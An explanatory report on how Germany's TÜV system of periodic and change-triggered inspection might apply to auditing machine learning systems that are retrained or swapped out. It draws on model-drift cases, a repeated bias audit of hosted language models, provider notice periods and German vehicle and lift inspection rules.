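# Periodic re-inspection on the TÜV model for machine learning systems that are retrained and updated

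## How German technical inspection is organised

Germany requires owners of cars, lifts and steam boilers to have them independently inspected periodically for as long as they are in use. Lifts and steam boilers must also be inspected before they are first used, while a new car normally needs only official approval of its design. The best-known inspectors work for the TÜV companies (*Technischer Überwachungsverein*, technical inspection association), and in everyday German "TÜV" also means the inspection itself. A car that passes gets a sticker showing the month and year its next inspection is due.

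Machine learning systems, which derive their behaviour from data instead of rules written by a programmer, also keep changing after they have been examined. Developers retrain them, adjust them or replace parts of them, so an audit from March may describe a system that is no longer in use by September. Under German inspection law, a date, change, defect or measurement can trigger a new inspection. Deciding which of these triggers would also work for AI is harder than the popular phrase "a TÜV for AI" suggests, partly because "TÜV" refers to several different things.

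### From boilers to cars

On 28 January 1865 a steam boiler exploded in a Mannheim brewery, killing the attendant and seriously injuring four men. The boiler's hull had a crack, the water ran low and the pressure rose. According to Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, a local history, an inspector could have found the crack in time, but the Grand Duchy of Baden had no inspectors. Neighbouring Prussia had required approval for boilers since 1831 and had sent officials to inspect them regularly since 1856.

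A year later 22 Baden businessmen founded a society for the supervision and insurance of steam boilers. It followed what Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV* describes as the English model of voluntary regular inspection. Few others joined until 1868, when the Baden trade ministry called on every boiler operator to sign up. The society could then afford its first engineer, Carl Isambert. On his first tour he found wedged safety valves, design faults and staff who did not know how to run the equipment. On his second he had far fewer complaints, and a year later he reported that none of the boilers he had inspected was in acute danger of exploding.

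That is an inspector's verdict on his own work, and the inspection companies' histories all describe a rapid fall in accidents without giving counts from before and after. Explosions continued while inspection societies were spreading to almost every part of the country. TÜV NORD's *From DÜV to TÜV* (2016) reports more than 200 explosions and nearly 200 deaths in the German Empire between 1877 and 1890. The early engineers also had no common standards. According to Meile der Innovationen, each expert decided what counted as a properly working boiler until 1881, when the profession agreed on binding principles for testing materials. Guidelines for calculating the strength of boiler bodies followed three years later.

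From 1871, members of an inspection association no longer had to admit a government inspector. Around 1900 the German states began handing over their inspection duties to the associations, which saved the states money and kept officials out of the factories. By then 28 associations with 273 engineers were looking after 89,000 boilers, about 326 per engineer. The associations next took on the inspection of lifts, electrical installations and motor vehicles.

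In 1906 Baden began to require an expert's report before an owner could put a car into operation. Regular inspection became a legal duty only with the national Road Traffic Licensing Regulations (StVZO) of 1938, the year in which the Mannheim boiler association took the name TÜV. Many owners ignored this duty, and Meile der Innovationen reports that they continued to do so after inspection every two years became compulsory in 1951. Compliance changed in 1961 with the introduction of a sticker on the rear number plate, which let anyone see that an inspection was overdue. An expired sticker meant a fine. Software has no number plate, so a re-audit regime for AI would need another way to make a lapsed audit visible.

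Today's TÜV companies are commercial groups that compete with one another. The largest are TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD. At least 25.1 percent of the shares in each company must belong to one of the associations, according to *150th anniversary of the foundation of TÜV*. Their biggest outside rival is DEKRA, founded in Berlin in 1925 as a motor vehicle inspection association. GTÜ and KÜS also inspect cars, so a car with "fresh TÜV" may have been inspected by an organisation other than TÜV.

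### Five functions behind one word

A car design needs type approval before cars built to it can be sold. The manufacturer submits the design, and engineers at a testing laboratory, often one belonging to a TÜV company or DEKRA, test examples of it. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (*Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt*, KBA) in Flensburg, or its counterpart in another EU country, then decides whether to approve the design. An approval covers every vehicle built to the design, so most cars are sold without an independent engineer having examined them individually. The KBA can withdraw an approval if the vehicles leaving the factory no longer match the design.

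Recurring inspection deals with the individual vehicle. Every registered vehicle must pass the main inspection (*Hauptuntersuchung*), for most private cars every two years. An engineer from TÜV, DEKRA or another recognised organisation examines parts such as the brakes, steering and lights, then issues or refuses an inspection sticker. If the car has serious defects, the owner must repair it and bring it back. If it is unsafe to drive, the engineer removes the old sticker and informs the local registration authority. Only that authority can ban the car from the road.

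Some modifications to a vehicle require an inspection whenever they are made, regardless of when the next periodic inspection is due. Each vehicle has an operating permit (*Betriebserlaubnis*), which normally follows from the type approval. A modification cancels the permit if it turns the car into a different kind of vehicle, is likely to endanger other road users, or worsens the car's exhaust or noise. An owner who fits different wheels or suspension may need an engineer to confirm that the new parts are safe on that car. Once a permit has lapsed, the owner needs an expert's report, and the registration authority can grant a new permit based on it.

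A recall addresses a defect that many vehicles share. Manufacturers usually start recalls themselves, but the KBA monitors vehicles already on the market and can order a recall. It can identify the owners of affected cars because it keeps the central vehicle register. The main inspection would be a poor substitute, because engineers see one car at a time and the last affected car might not come in for two years or more.

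The national accreditation body, the *Deutsche Akkreditierungsstelle* (DAkkS), assesses whether inspection and certification bodies are competent and impartial, under standards described in a later section. It can restrict, suspend or withdraw an accreditation, but it does not rule on individual cars or grant permission to inspect them. The German states grant that permission by recognising the organisations that carry out main inspections, and the KBA recognises the laboratories that test for type approval.

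The engineer who inspects a vehicle issues a finding but has little power beyond that, and a public authority holds the stronger sanctions. A TÜV for AI would need both an inspector and an authority that can impose sanctions.

### Lifts, boilers and other installations

The two branches of the German regime relevant to AI are vehicles and what the law calls installations requiring monitoring (*überwachungsbedürftige Anlagen*). These installations are lifts, steam boilers and other pressure equipment, and installations in places with a risk of explosion. The Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health (*Betriebssicherheitsverordnung*) makes the operator responsible for having them inspected before first use, after certain changes, and periodically. For the more dangerous equipment, the operator must use an approved inspection body, again often TÜV or DEKRA.

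The same five functions exist for lifts and boiler plants, but different bodies perform them, and the KBA is not involved. A lift manufacturer goes through an EU procedure before sale, and German state authorities can order a dangerous product off the market or shut down an installation. Unlike a car, a lift or boiler plant is assembled on site for one building or factory. Engineers must check it there before anyone uses it, because approved components can still make an unsafe installation. A hospital or bank that builds a bought-in AI model into its own software, with its own data and staff, is closer to a lift operator than to a car owner. This comparison matters when the owner of the software and the maker of the model are different companies.

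### What there is to inspect in an AI system

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, such as a loan application into a score or a question into an answer. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A big language model has many billions of them. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than developers choosing them by hand. It runs through example data, compares the model's outputs with the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this until the results are good enough. After training, the weights usually stay fixed until somebody changes them.

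Retraining means running a training procedure again, usually on newer data, to replace a model already in use. In fine-tuning, developers continue training a finished model on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make a general language model better at medical letters. Both produce a new set of weights, and the product may well keep its old name.

Besides the model, an AI system includes the software that prepares the inputs, the instructions a language model receives before each conversation, the filters on its answers, and settings such as the score below which a bank refuses a loan. Any of these can change while the model's weights stay the same. Buehler (2022), giving evidence to the German parliament for the TÜV-Verband, which represents the TÜV companies, said that when a system combines several AI components, its risk depends on how they work together and may not follow from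 the risk of each component. He wanted assessors to judge the whole system, with an independent check where necessary.

Many businesses now use hosted models, which run on the provider's servers and which customers reach only by name. Customers send requests and receive replies but never hold the weights. A provider can therefore put a different model behind the same name, and neither the customer nor an auditor the customer hires has the weights to compare. This is like a manufacturer replacing the engine of every car overnight, though car makers have also begun to alter vehicles remotely through software updates.

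An audit is an examination of an AI system against stated criteria by people independent of those who built it. A re-audit is a new full or partial audit of a system that has been audited before. Some audits are voluntary and result in a report or a seal. A conformity assessment has the narrower purpose of showing whether a product or an AI system meets its legal requirements. The company that makes the product can sometimes carry out the assessment alone. In other cases the law requires a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated for the task. TÜV companies already serve as notified bodies for medical devices.

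The EU AI Act uses both routes. It classes certain systems as high-risk, including many that companies use to recruit staff or judge creditworthiness, and lets providers assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves. During negotiations on the law, the TÜV-Verband (2023) rejected this approach and asked for compulsory certification of all high-risk systems by notified bodies, arguing that only an independent examination can rule out a conflict of interest for the provider. The association has a commercial interest, since its members would sell the examinations, but its argument still deserves an answer because German car owners cannot issue their own inspection stickers either.

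### The calls for an "Algorithmen-TÜV"

The idea of applying the TÜV to software predates the AI Act. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) asked for an *Algorithmen-TÜV* (TÜV for algorithms) in *Verbraucher vor Diskriminierung in der digitalen Welt schützen* (2017), a demand for that year's federal election. It was worried about credit scores, personalised prices and search rankings whose workings companies kept secret. It used the term to mean a right of access that would let supervisory authorities check algorithms and the resulting decisions despite trade secrets. The demand does not mention approval before use or a date for re-inspection. In July 2017 Heiko Maas, then justice minister, made a similar proposal without using the TÜV label, calling for stronger control of algorithms and a legal framework to prevent the use of discriminatory ones (BMJV, *Zusammenleben in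 der digitalen Gesellschaft*, 2017).

Klaus Müller, who headed vzbv, gave a fuller version that December in *Algorithmen transparent gestalten* (Müller, 2017). He proposed a system of several parts, including an officer for algorithms inside companies and an association "ähnlich wie der TÜV" (similar to the TÜV) to audit algorithms. Experts bound to secrecy could check whether a system was lawful, whether it suited its purpose and how it affected people. He wanted this only for systems with significant consequences, such as one that calculates insurance premiums, and not for a drinks machine on a station platform.

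Müller said that whether to check a system before or after it goes into use should depend on the case, and that prior approval was advisable only for a few systems, such as those for autonomous driving. The federation (vzbv) took the same position in its theses, *Algorithmische Entscheidungsfindung*, and its later position paper, *Algorithmenkontrolle* (2019), separates control before use in sensitive fields from control afterwards. A check afterwards can catch a system that has changed, but Müller did not propose repeating it after retraining or at intervals, as in the familiar TÜV inspection of cars.

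In their 2018 coalition agreement, quoted in a study published by vzbv (2019), the federal governing parties promised in general terms to make decisions, services and products based on algorithms and AI open to checking, especially for discrimination and fraud. In 2023 the digital ministry and the national academy of engineering, acatech, commissioned an initiative to develop a test seal, but VDE's *Newly founded MISSION KI initiative develops seal of approval for artificial intelligence* (2023) describes the seal as voluntary. Consumer advocates still demand control of algorithms, as in Verbraucherzentrale Rheinland-Pfalz's *Algorithmen kontrollieren und Verbraucher:innen vor Diskriminierung schützen* (2025), written for the 2026 state election.

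By 2026 the debate was more about AI (*KI* in German, hence "KI-TÜV") than about algorithms. In September 2026 the TÜV-Verband, the inspection industry's association, also called for compulsory tests of the most capable AI models before they may enter the market, carried out by authorities or by independent testing organisations with a public mandate. Its president, Dirk Stenkamp, cited recent security incidents. Among the five functions, this is close to type approval, which is a decision about a model before release. The TÜV companies are also preparing a joint voluntary certification programme, due to enter regular operation in 2027.

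The TÜV organisations have yet to settle what they would look for in an AI system. *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will* (Jürgens, June 2026) described the TÜV's AI Lab as having to work out how to recognise that an AI deserves trust. Boiler engineers were in roughly the same position before 1881. In the newspaper Stuttgarter Nachrichten, *Wie gut KI ist* (2026) asked whether ChatGPT and its competitors would ever get a TÜV sticker. The sticker on a car shows an expiry date, but a test before market entry does not set one.

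## How a machine learning system changes after its audit

An auditor examines an AI system as it is on the day of the test, and four kinds of change can later make the report out of date. The company that operates the system may retrain or fine-tune the model. If the model is hosted, its provider may replace or reconfigure it. Either company may alter the instructions, tools or filters around the model. Finally, the inputs may change while the system stays the same. A change can trigger a re-audit only if somebody knows about it, so it matters who makes each change and who can see it.

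### Who makes the change and who can see it

An operator that retrains its own model knows when it did so and can keep both sets of weights, so an auditor can compare the two versions, but it is harder to find out what the retraining did. Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *AI Impermanence*, interviewed 26 developers, auditors and researchers, who said that even experts struggle to tell whether new data will change a model slightly or substantially. They gave fear of unwanted changes as one of the main reasons companies leave their models unchanged. Companies that retrained a model for use in another region often had to restore the old version. Even repeated training on the same data can produce models that behave differently, as a later section explains.

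A few systems keep learning while they are in use. They have no release date that could trigger a re-inspection, and typically nobody checks the new data before the model learns from it.

With a hosted model, the provider changes the model, but the customer remains answerable for decisions made with it. On 8 October 2026, for example, Google announced in its online changelog for developers that it was sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. The old name kept working, so a customer who missed the announcement would still have received answers.

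Both the company using a model and the model's provider can change the system around it. A bank might rewrite the instructions it gives a language model or connect it to a new database, and the provider might put a stricter filter on the answers. An auditor who checks only the weights would miss these changes.

When a system's inputs shift, no one announces it, because no one decided on the change. The inputs sometimes look unusual, but only comparing the system's predictions with what actually happened can confirm that its accuracy has fallen.

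### Instacart in March 2020

The American delivery service Instacart sends shoppers into stores to collect customers' groceries and uses a model to predict whether each product will be on the shelf. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reported that those predictions became increasingly inaccurate from mid-March 2020. A metric based on how many items the shoppers found fell from 93 to 61 percent.

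The model had learned from several weeks of data, and customers who used to buy toilet paper occasionally were now emptying the shelves. Instacart's engineers limited the training data to no more than the last ten days, ran the predictions hourly instead of every three hours, and adjusted the model's settings. By June the figure had recovered to about 85 percent. Progressive Grocer's *Instacart Has Algorithms for Avocados* reports that the company later put it above 90 percent again.

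Brecker and colleagues describe the episode as a drop in prediction accuracy, but the model was probably not the only cause. The metric appears to be what Progressive Grocer calls the "found rate", which measures how often an item is on the shelf where it should be. Empty shelves lower that rate too. Instacart can also raise it by being more cautious and showing customers fewer products, at the risk of hiding some that are in stock.

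Instacart also explained that its models need many new observations before they adapt to a sudden shift. It therefore built adjustable thresholds for how likely a product must be to be in stock before it is shown as available. Instacart can change these thresholds in a crisis without retraining the models. An audit from February 2020 would have covered neither the retrained models nor the new settings that Instacart came to use in response to changed inputs.

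Instacart could measure the problem because its shoppers marked items as found or not found. Its engineers noticed when the metric fell, though Brecker and colleagues suspect that they noticed too late. Other companies have to wait much longer for such feedback. A bank may wait years to learn which of its borrowers default. The property company Zillow used an algorithm to value the houses it was buying and was slow to detect that the algorithm had not kept up with the market. Brecker and colleagues put the loss at $304 million, and Zillow closed its house-buying business in November 2021.

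### ChatGPT in 2023

Outsiders can measure how a hosted model has changed if the provider keeps an old version available. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. Both models are long out of date, but the comparison still shows how uneven an update's effects can be.

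Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, about what guessing would achieve, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50 to 76 percent. Over the same period, the number of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21 to 5 out of 100, while GPT-3.5's rose from 2 to 8.

Whether GPT-4 got better or worse at writing computer code depended on the measure. The share of its answers that ran without editing dropped from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. After Chen and colleagues removed this extra text, they found that the share of correct programs had risen from 52 to 70 percent. The update would therefore have helped a programmer who copied out the code, but it would have caused failures at a company that fed the answers straight into other software.

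*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, criticised the paper's first version and argued that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but not its ability. The first version had tested only prime numbers. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite", so neither could do the task. The revised paper includes composite numbers and still reports the drop. However, Chen and colleagues drew these numbers at random, so many were even or ended in five and were easy to recognise as composite. The critics had left out numbers with small factors.

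The dispute over ability is less important for an audit, because an audit tests what a system does. Even the critics warned that a change in behaviour can break products built on a model.

### The same audit a year later

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined what such changes do to an audit that somebody has already relied on. In a simulation of a venture capital fund, a language model read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Each comparison kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's gender, origin and university. Names signalled gender and six origins, including French, Han Chinese and Roma. The universities were either elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) or non-elite (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology).

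Each model judged each of the 216 founder profiles 25 times. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026, then ran six models on six different pitches in October 2026. The models answered 248,400 requests over the 13 months.

By September 2026, only one of the original four models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available in the same way under its old name. Google and Mistral had retired theirs. Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek model, had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used.

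Facchini tested GPT-4.1, the surviving model, in 2025 and again a year later with an identical prompt. He measured each preference with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average investment divided by the spread of the amounts. A value of 0.2 conventionally counts as a small effect. The model's preference for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37, or from about €17,000 to about €13,000 per founder. A preference for French over White American names disappeared, and the penalties for Chinese and British universities shrank by 60 and 79 percent respectively.

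Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large across all nine measured effects (p = 0.005). The evidence for each separate change is weaker. Facchini used only 36 founder names, and in the stricter analysis that accounts for this, no single change remains significant after correction for multiple tests. There is also no record of which model produced the 2025 responses.

Nobody knows how much these models normally vary from one run to the next. When Facchini repeated the test after five weeks, GPT-4.1's elite premium was steady at 0.38. The premium in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had risen from 0.71 to 0.88, though its name had not changed. With only one repeat per model, Facchini could not say whether the rise was a real change or noise.

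Every model favoured elite founders in all 16 runs on the original pitch, so replacing a model did not remove the preference, though it could change its form. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, among funded founders, gave them about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave those it funded only about €9,000 more, so an auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported a large improvement.

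The overall pattern of effects differed between the old and new model in all four pairs. For Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, Facchini had to compare a 2025 test with a 2026 test, so a year had also passed. Only OpenAI's two models were tested on the same day, and the change in the elite premium between them was not significant after correction.

Facchini also varied the start-up's business in the pitch, from financial technology to healthcare. The elite premium was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the other five models, the premium's size still varied with the pitch, by a factor of up to 2.7 within a single model.

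These results all come from one kind of decision about invented founders. Facchini chose the elite premium because it was large and common to many models, and does not claim it is unfair. Other properties may behave differently. In 2023, for instance, GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's responses to sensitive questions changed in opposite directions.

### How much warning providers give

In October 2026 Facchini also reviewed the public documentation and contracts of six firms. The table shows the minimum notice that five of them state for retiring a generally available model, and what happened to the models in the study.

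| Company | Stated minimum notice | Models in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months' notice |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months' notice |
| Google | None for stable models | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months' notice; Gemini 3.7 Flash: requests redirected to its successor |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: still in service |
| Together AI, host of DeepSeek | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1: a removal date only |

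All of these periods are much shorter than a year. OpenAI and Mistral both gave less notice than their policies state. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. It does not always give less notice than its policy states. Its list of retirements shows six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3, and three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

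When OpenAI retires a hosted model, it also shuts down the versions that customers have fine-tuned. On 6 January 2027, it will stop existing customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs on its self-service platform, and it plans to retire GPT-4.1 on 14 January. A company that has audited its own fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 will lose that version, and after 6 January it will not be able to fine-tune a replacement on that platform.

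The notice periods are also easy to change. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice, but Facchini found that the promise is in the documentation and not in the commercial terms. None of the public contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same, although large customers may negotiate better terms.

Several providers offer fixed versions under a dated name. Of these, only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model itself will not change, but the promise does not cover the infrastructure, filters or default settings. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back into service with the same weights and a new safety filter. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output.

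### When audit evidence expires

Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can make an audit out of date. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model under the name but changes how it runs, as Anthropic did with its new filter. In product drift, the provider removes the model or puts a different one under the same name, as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google published the date of its switch, so an auditor could look it up. Providers often publish no date for version drift, and Facchini could not tell from the answers alone which kind of drift had affected GPT-4.1.

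From this Facchini develops a theory of "evidence anchoring", about how long an audit result can serve as evidence. This depends on whether the audited property belongs to one particular model or to a whole class of models, perhaps because they learned from similar data, and on whether the organisation answerable for the system also controls changes to the model. A hospital knows when its audit no longer applies if it runs the model on its own servers and decides when to replace it, but not if it uses a hosted model. A bias shared by the whole class will probably survive the next replacement, but the hospital's evidence about it will describe a model that is no longer in use.

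Facchini proposes two remedies. Auditors could test the same property across a provider's successive models, or the law could require providers to announce changes, keep fixed versions stable and state in every response which model produced it.

Testing across models would help to show whether a bias persists, but it would not show how large the bias is in the model now in use. An auditor would need that figure to apply any rule that sets a numerical limit. The DeepSeek result also shows that a bias can move from one measure to another. The second remedy is closer to German type approval, which works only because someone can compare the cars leaving the factory with the approved design.

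The theory still needs testing. Facchini developed it after collecting the 2025 and September 2026 results, and the experiments cover only hosted models and a property that the whole class seems to share.

### Update opacity

Updates also affect the people who use a system every day. A doctor may enter the same patient data in May and again in June, after an update, and receive two different risk scores. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use the term "update opacity" for cases where expert users cannot explain why the current version gives a different output from the previous one for the same input. This differs from the familiar complaint that AI is a black box, because a doctor who never understood the model's workings may still have learned from experience when to trust it, and an update can make that experience misleading.

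Ferrario and Hatherley give several reasons why a doctor may be unable to find out how a system has changed. The developer may have kept no usable record of the change. If a record exists, the doctor may not have access to it, may be unable to read it during an emergency, or may find it too technical to help. The customer of a hosted model often faces the first two problems together, because the provider holds any records that exist.

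Telling users about every update would not solve this, because they would soon stop reading the notices. Telling them nothing would leave them relying on a system that has changed without their knowledge, and stopping all updates would let the system become outdated. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest setting thresholds in advance and informing users when a change is large enough to affect how much they should trust the system. Many such changes would not meet the legal test for a new conformity assessment, which a later section describes. But the thresholds would work only for properties that somebody measures, so a shift like DeepSeek's could still go unreported.

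Two copies of one system can also diverge, for example when two hospitals each retrain their copy on their own patients' data. An audit at one hospital then no longer describes the system at the other, even though both bought the same product.

### Wear and updates

The main inspection of a car mostly checks for wear. Brake pads, for example, get thinner, usually over months or years of driving. An engineer can see or measure this wear, and it does not spread from one car to others. Because wear happens at a roughly predictable rate, lawmakers can choose an inspection interval short enough to catch most of it in time.

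A model's weights change only when people intervene, not through wear, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* explains, and the change can be sudden and very widespread. Google's redirect gave everyone still using the name Gemini 3.7 Flash a different model, and an auditor sending test questions under that name would have had no wear to inspect.

An update can improve one property of a model and harm another, whereas wear only makes a brake pad worse. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* compares the new model with 3.7 Flash on seven tests. The new model scored higher on six, including a rise from 81.6 to 90.8 percent on the coding test Terminal-bench 2.1, and 0.3 points lower on the seventh, which is too little to matter. None of the seven measures how the model treats people from different backgrounds. In Facchini's test, the elite premium was 0.41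 for the old model and 0.61 for the new one. This is a single comparison, with measurements taken five weeks apart, but a customer reading Google's figures would have had no reason to look for the increase.

The contrast with wear is weaker when a system stays the same but its inputs drift. Brecker and colleagues give the example of a model that perfectly predicted three years ago how many rolls a bakery should bake. It would most likely be wrong today, although nobody has changed it. Like wear, this kind of decline can be slow and can differ from place to place. Wear sometimes causes it, too. The interviewees mentioned production machines that degrade with age, so that a model monitoring them no longer receives the kind of data it was trained on.

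Drift is harder to inspect than wear. An engineer can measure a tyre in the workshop, but an auditor who has only the model cannot tell whether it still suits current conditions. The auditor also needs recent inputs and, for a firm answer, the outcomes that followed. Drift can be fast, as when Instacart's figure fell within weeks. Machines can fail suddenly too, but an inspection could have found the crack in the Mannheim boiler before the explosion. An inspection every year or two could catch the bakery's problem, but it would catch a replaced model only if it happened to fall soon after the switch.

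## Inspection at fixed intervals

Scheduling inspections at fixed intervals is the simplest way to trigger them, because nobody has to notice a fault or report a modification first. German law sets such intervals for vehicles, lifts and boilers, and some AI rules now do too. Their value depends on how fast the inspected system changes and on whether finding defects prevents harm.

### Intervals for cars, lorries and buses

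The *Straßenverkehrs-Zulassungs-Ordnung* (StVZO; Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 2022) contains the rules for vehicles. Section 29 requires owners to have their vehicles examined regularly at their own expense. Annex VIII sets the intervals and the consequences of a defect, and Annex VIIIa describes the examination. The table shows the intervals for some common vehicles.

| Vehicle | Main inspection | Additional safety inspection |
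|---|---|---|
| Private car | After 3 years, then every 2 years | None |
| Motorcycle | Every 2 years | None |
| Taxi or ambulance | Every year | None |
| Lorry up to 3.5 tonnes | Every 2 years | None |
| Lorry over 12 tonnes | Every year | After the first 2 years, 6 months after each main inspection |
| Bus | Every year | In the second and third years, 6 months after each main inspection; later, after 3, 6 and 9 months |

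The safety inspection is narrower than the main inspection. It covers the chassis, steering, tyres, wheels and brakes, and an authorised garage may carry it out. An operator who misses one must submit the vehicle for a full main inspection combined with a safety inspection.

Vehicles that are heavy, carry many passengers or spend all day on the road generally have shorter intervals. A rental car needs a main inspection every year, but if one customer rents it for at least three years, the interval is two years, as for a private car. Lawmakers cannot know how hard a particular car will be driven, so they set the interval by its weight and purpose. Age generally has little effect, and a 15-year-old private car has the same two-year interval as a five-year-old one. Motorhomes between 3.5 and 7.5 tonnes are an exception, since their interval falls from two years to one after the first six years.

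An AI regulator could group systems in a similar way, for example by how many people they affect or how serious their decisions are. It would also need to consider how often each system changes, a factor with no close equivalent among cars.

The duty to have a vehicle inspected pauses while the vehicle is officially out of service. If an inspection fell due before or during that time, the owner must have it done when the vehicle returns to the road. A similar rule for AI would cover a model that its provider withdraws and later puts back into service.

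### What the engineer decides

A main inspection of a car takes about 30 minutes, according to FIM-Portal's *Hauptuntersuchung Abnahme*, an official description of the service. The engineer checks whether the car is safe, meets environmental requirements and complies with the construction rules that apply to it. The inspection begins with a short drive at 8 km/h or more, which prepares the brakes for testing.

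Germany has applied the EU's common rules on testing roadworthiness and assessing defects since 20 May 2018, according to the European Commission's *General information* on German vehicle documents. Germany revised its inspection guideline at the same time, and Krafthand's *Technische Mitteilungen zu HU, AU und SP* (2018), a supplement for garages, explained the guideline's four grades of defect.

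| Grade | Inspection sticker | What the owner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The engineer may issue it | Repair the defect within a month |
| Significant | The engineer refuses it | Repair the defect and bring the car back within a month |
| Dangerous | The engineer refuses it | The same, but drive the car only home or to a garage until then |
| Unroadworthy | The engineer removes the old one and informs the registration authority | Stop driving the car on public roads |

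The second visit is a partial re-inspection, limited in principle to the repairs. If some defects remain or the engineer notices new ones, the owner still has only the original month to fix them. After that month, the engineer must carry out a complete new main inspection. The motoring club ADAC is lobbying to extend the deadline to two months because owners increasingly struggle to get a garage appointment or spare parts in time (*Verlängerung der Frist zur Wiedervorführung nach nicht bestandener Hauptuntersuchung*, 2025). In August 2026, its entry in the parliamentary lobbying register still listed this demand.

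These grades separate three decisions that an AI audit might merge: whether the system passes, how soon its operator must correct a fault, and whether people may keep using it until then. For example, an auditor could class an outdated user manual as minor, and a recruitment model that rejects qualified applicants of one sex as dangerous. An AI regime would also need a deadline for the partial re-audit. Given ADAC's complaint, that deadline should probably depend on how long repairs take, since retraining a model and testing the result may take more than a month.

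Under section 29, the sticker certifies the car's condition only "zum Zeitpunkt dieser Untersuchung" (at the time of this inspection). It does not guarantee that the car will remain safe until the date shown. But the engineer can note in the report that a part is starting to wear or rust and will probably become defective later.

The report also records the vehicle identification number, the odometer reading, the date and time, each defect and its grade, and the brake measurements, so a later reader can tell exactly which car the engineer saw and how far it had travelled. For a hosted model, a name and a date are not enough to identify the version an inspector tested.

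### What happens when an owner is late

The sticker becomes invalid at the end of the month it shows, and the authority may then ban or restrict the use of the car until it has a valid one. In practice, the first consequences are milder. The law firm Stolle RG lists fines for 2026 that start at 15 euros when an owner is more than two months late and rise to 60 euros, plus a point on the driver's record in Flensburg, after more than eight months.

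The Bavarian interior ministry's FAQ page, *Häufig gestellte Fragen*, explains that the fee is 20 percent higher when a car's inspection is three months overdue, because the engineer must examine the car more thoroughly and will probably find more defects. This idea is useful for AI, where an operator who has skipped an audit could face a fuller one instead of only a fine.

From 1999 the German authorities counted the next interval from the month the last inspection had been due, so an owner who came three months late received a sticker valid for only 21 months. The states did not apply this rule uniformly, and Germany abolished it in July 2012. A late owner now gets the full 24 months, so someone who is always three months late has fewer inspections over the life of the car.

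### Maximum intervals for lifts and boilers

For lifts and boilers, the Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health sets only the maximum interval between inspections. A lift needs a main inspection at least every two years and an intermediate inspection about halfway between, so an engineer normally visits once a year. For the larger steam boilers, the maximum interval is one year for an external inspection, three years for an internal one and nine years for a strength test. The operator has to shut the boiler down for the internal inspection, and the strength test puts it under more pressure than normal operation does.

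Within these limits the operator must assess the risks and choose an interval over which the equipment will remain safe. A lift in a busy hospital may need a shorter interval than the same lift in a small office building. The inspection body checks whether the interval is suitable. Since 2015 each lift cabin has had to display the month and year of the next inspection, as car number plates do.

This arrangement suits AI better than the fixed interval for cars. The law could set a maximum of, say, one year and require the operator to justify its chosen interval using the system's record of changes. The auditor would check the reasoning. Like boiler inspectors, auditors could repeat quick tests often and carry out laborious ones, such as a full review of the training data, less often. However, operators have an incentive to choose the longest interval they can defend, and those using a hosted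 model may not know how often it changes.

### How many vehicles fail

The TÜV-Verband publishes inspection results for cars every year. *TÜV-Report 2027* (Hesse, 2026) covers the newest set, about 9.7 million main inspections between July 2025 and June 2026. Engineers found significant or dangerous defects in 20.9 percent of cars and only minor defects in another 12.4 percent. The remaining 66.7 percent had no defects.

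The failure rate had risen for several years before this slight fall. The TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Report 2026* (2025) gives rates of 17.9 percent for the 2022 edition and 21.5 percent for the 2026 edition. Cars on German roads have also become older, averaging 10.9 years in the latest figures, so the rise does not show that cars of a given age are in worse condition. The failure rate also understates how many cars develop faults, because many owners have a garage repair their car just before the inspection.

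Defect rates can differ more between models than between age groups. Among cars two to three years old, 2.3 percent of Mazda CX-60s had significant defects, compared with 18.5 percent of Tesla Model Ys. The Model Ys had been driven further than average for their age, 58,000 kilometres against 47,000, but the extra distance is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. The rate for all cars aged ten to eleven years was 21.9 percent, only a little higher than for the Model Ys. By law, both models are due for their first inspection after three years.

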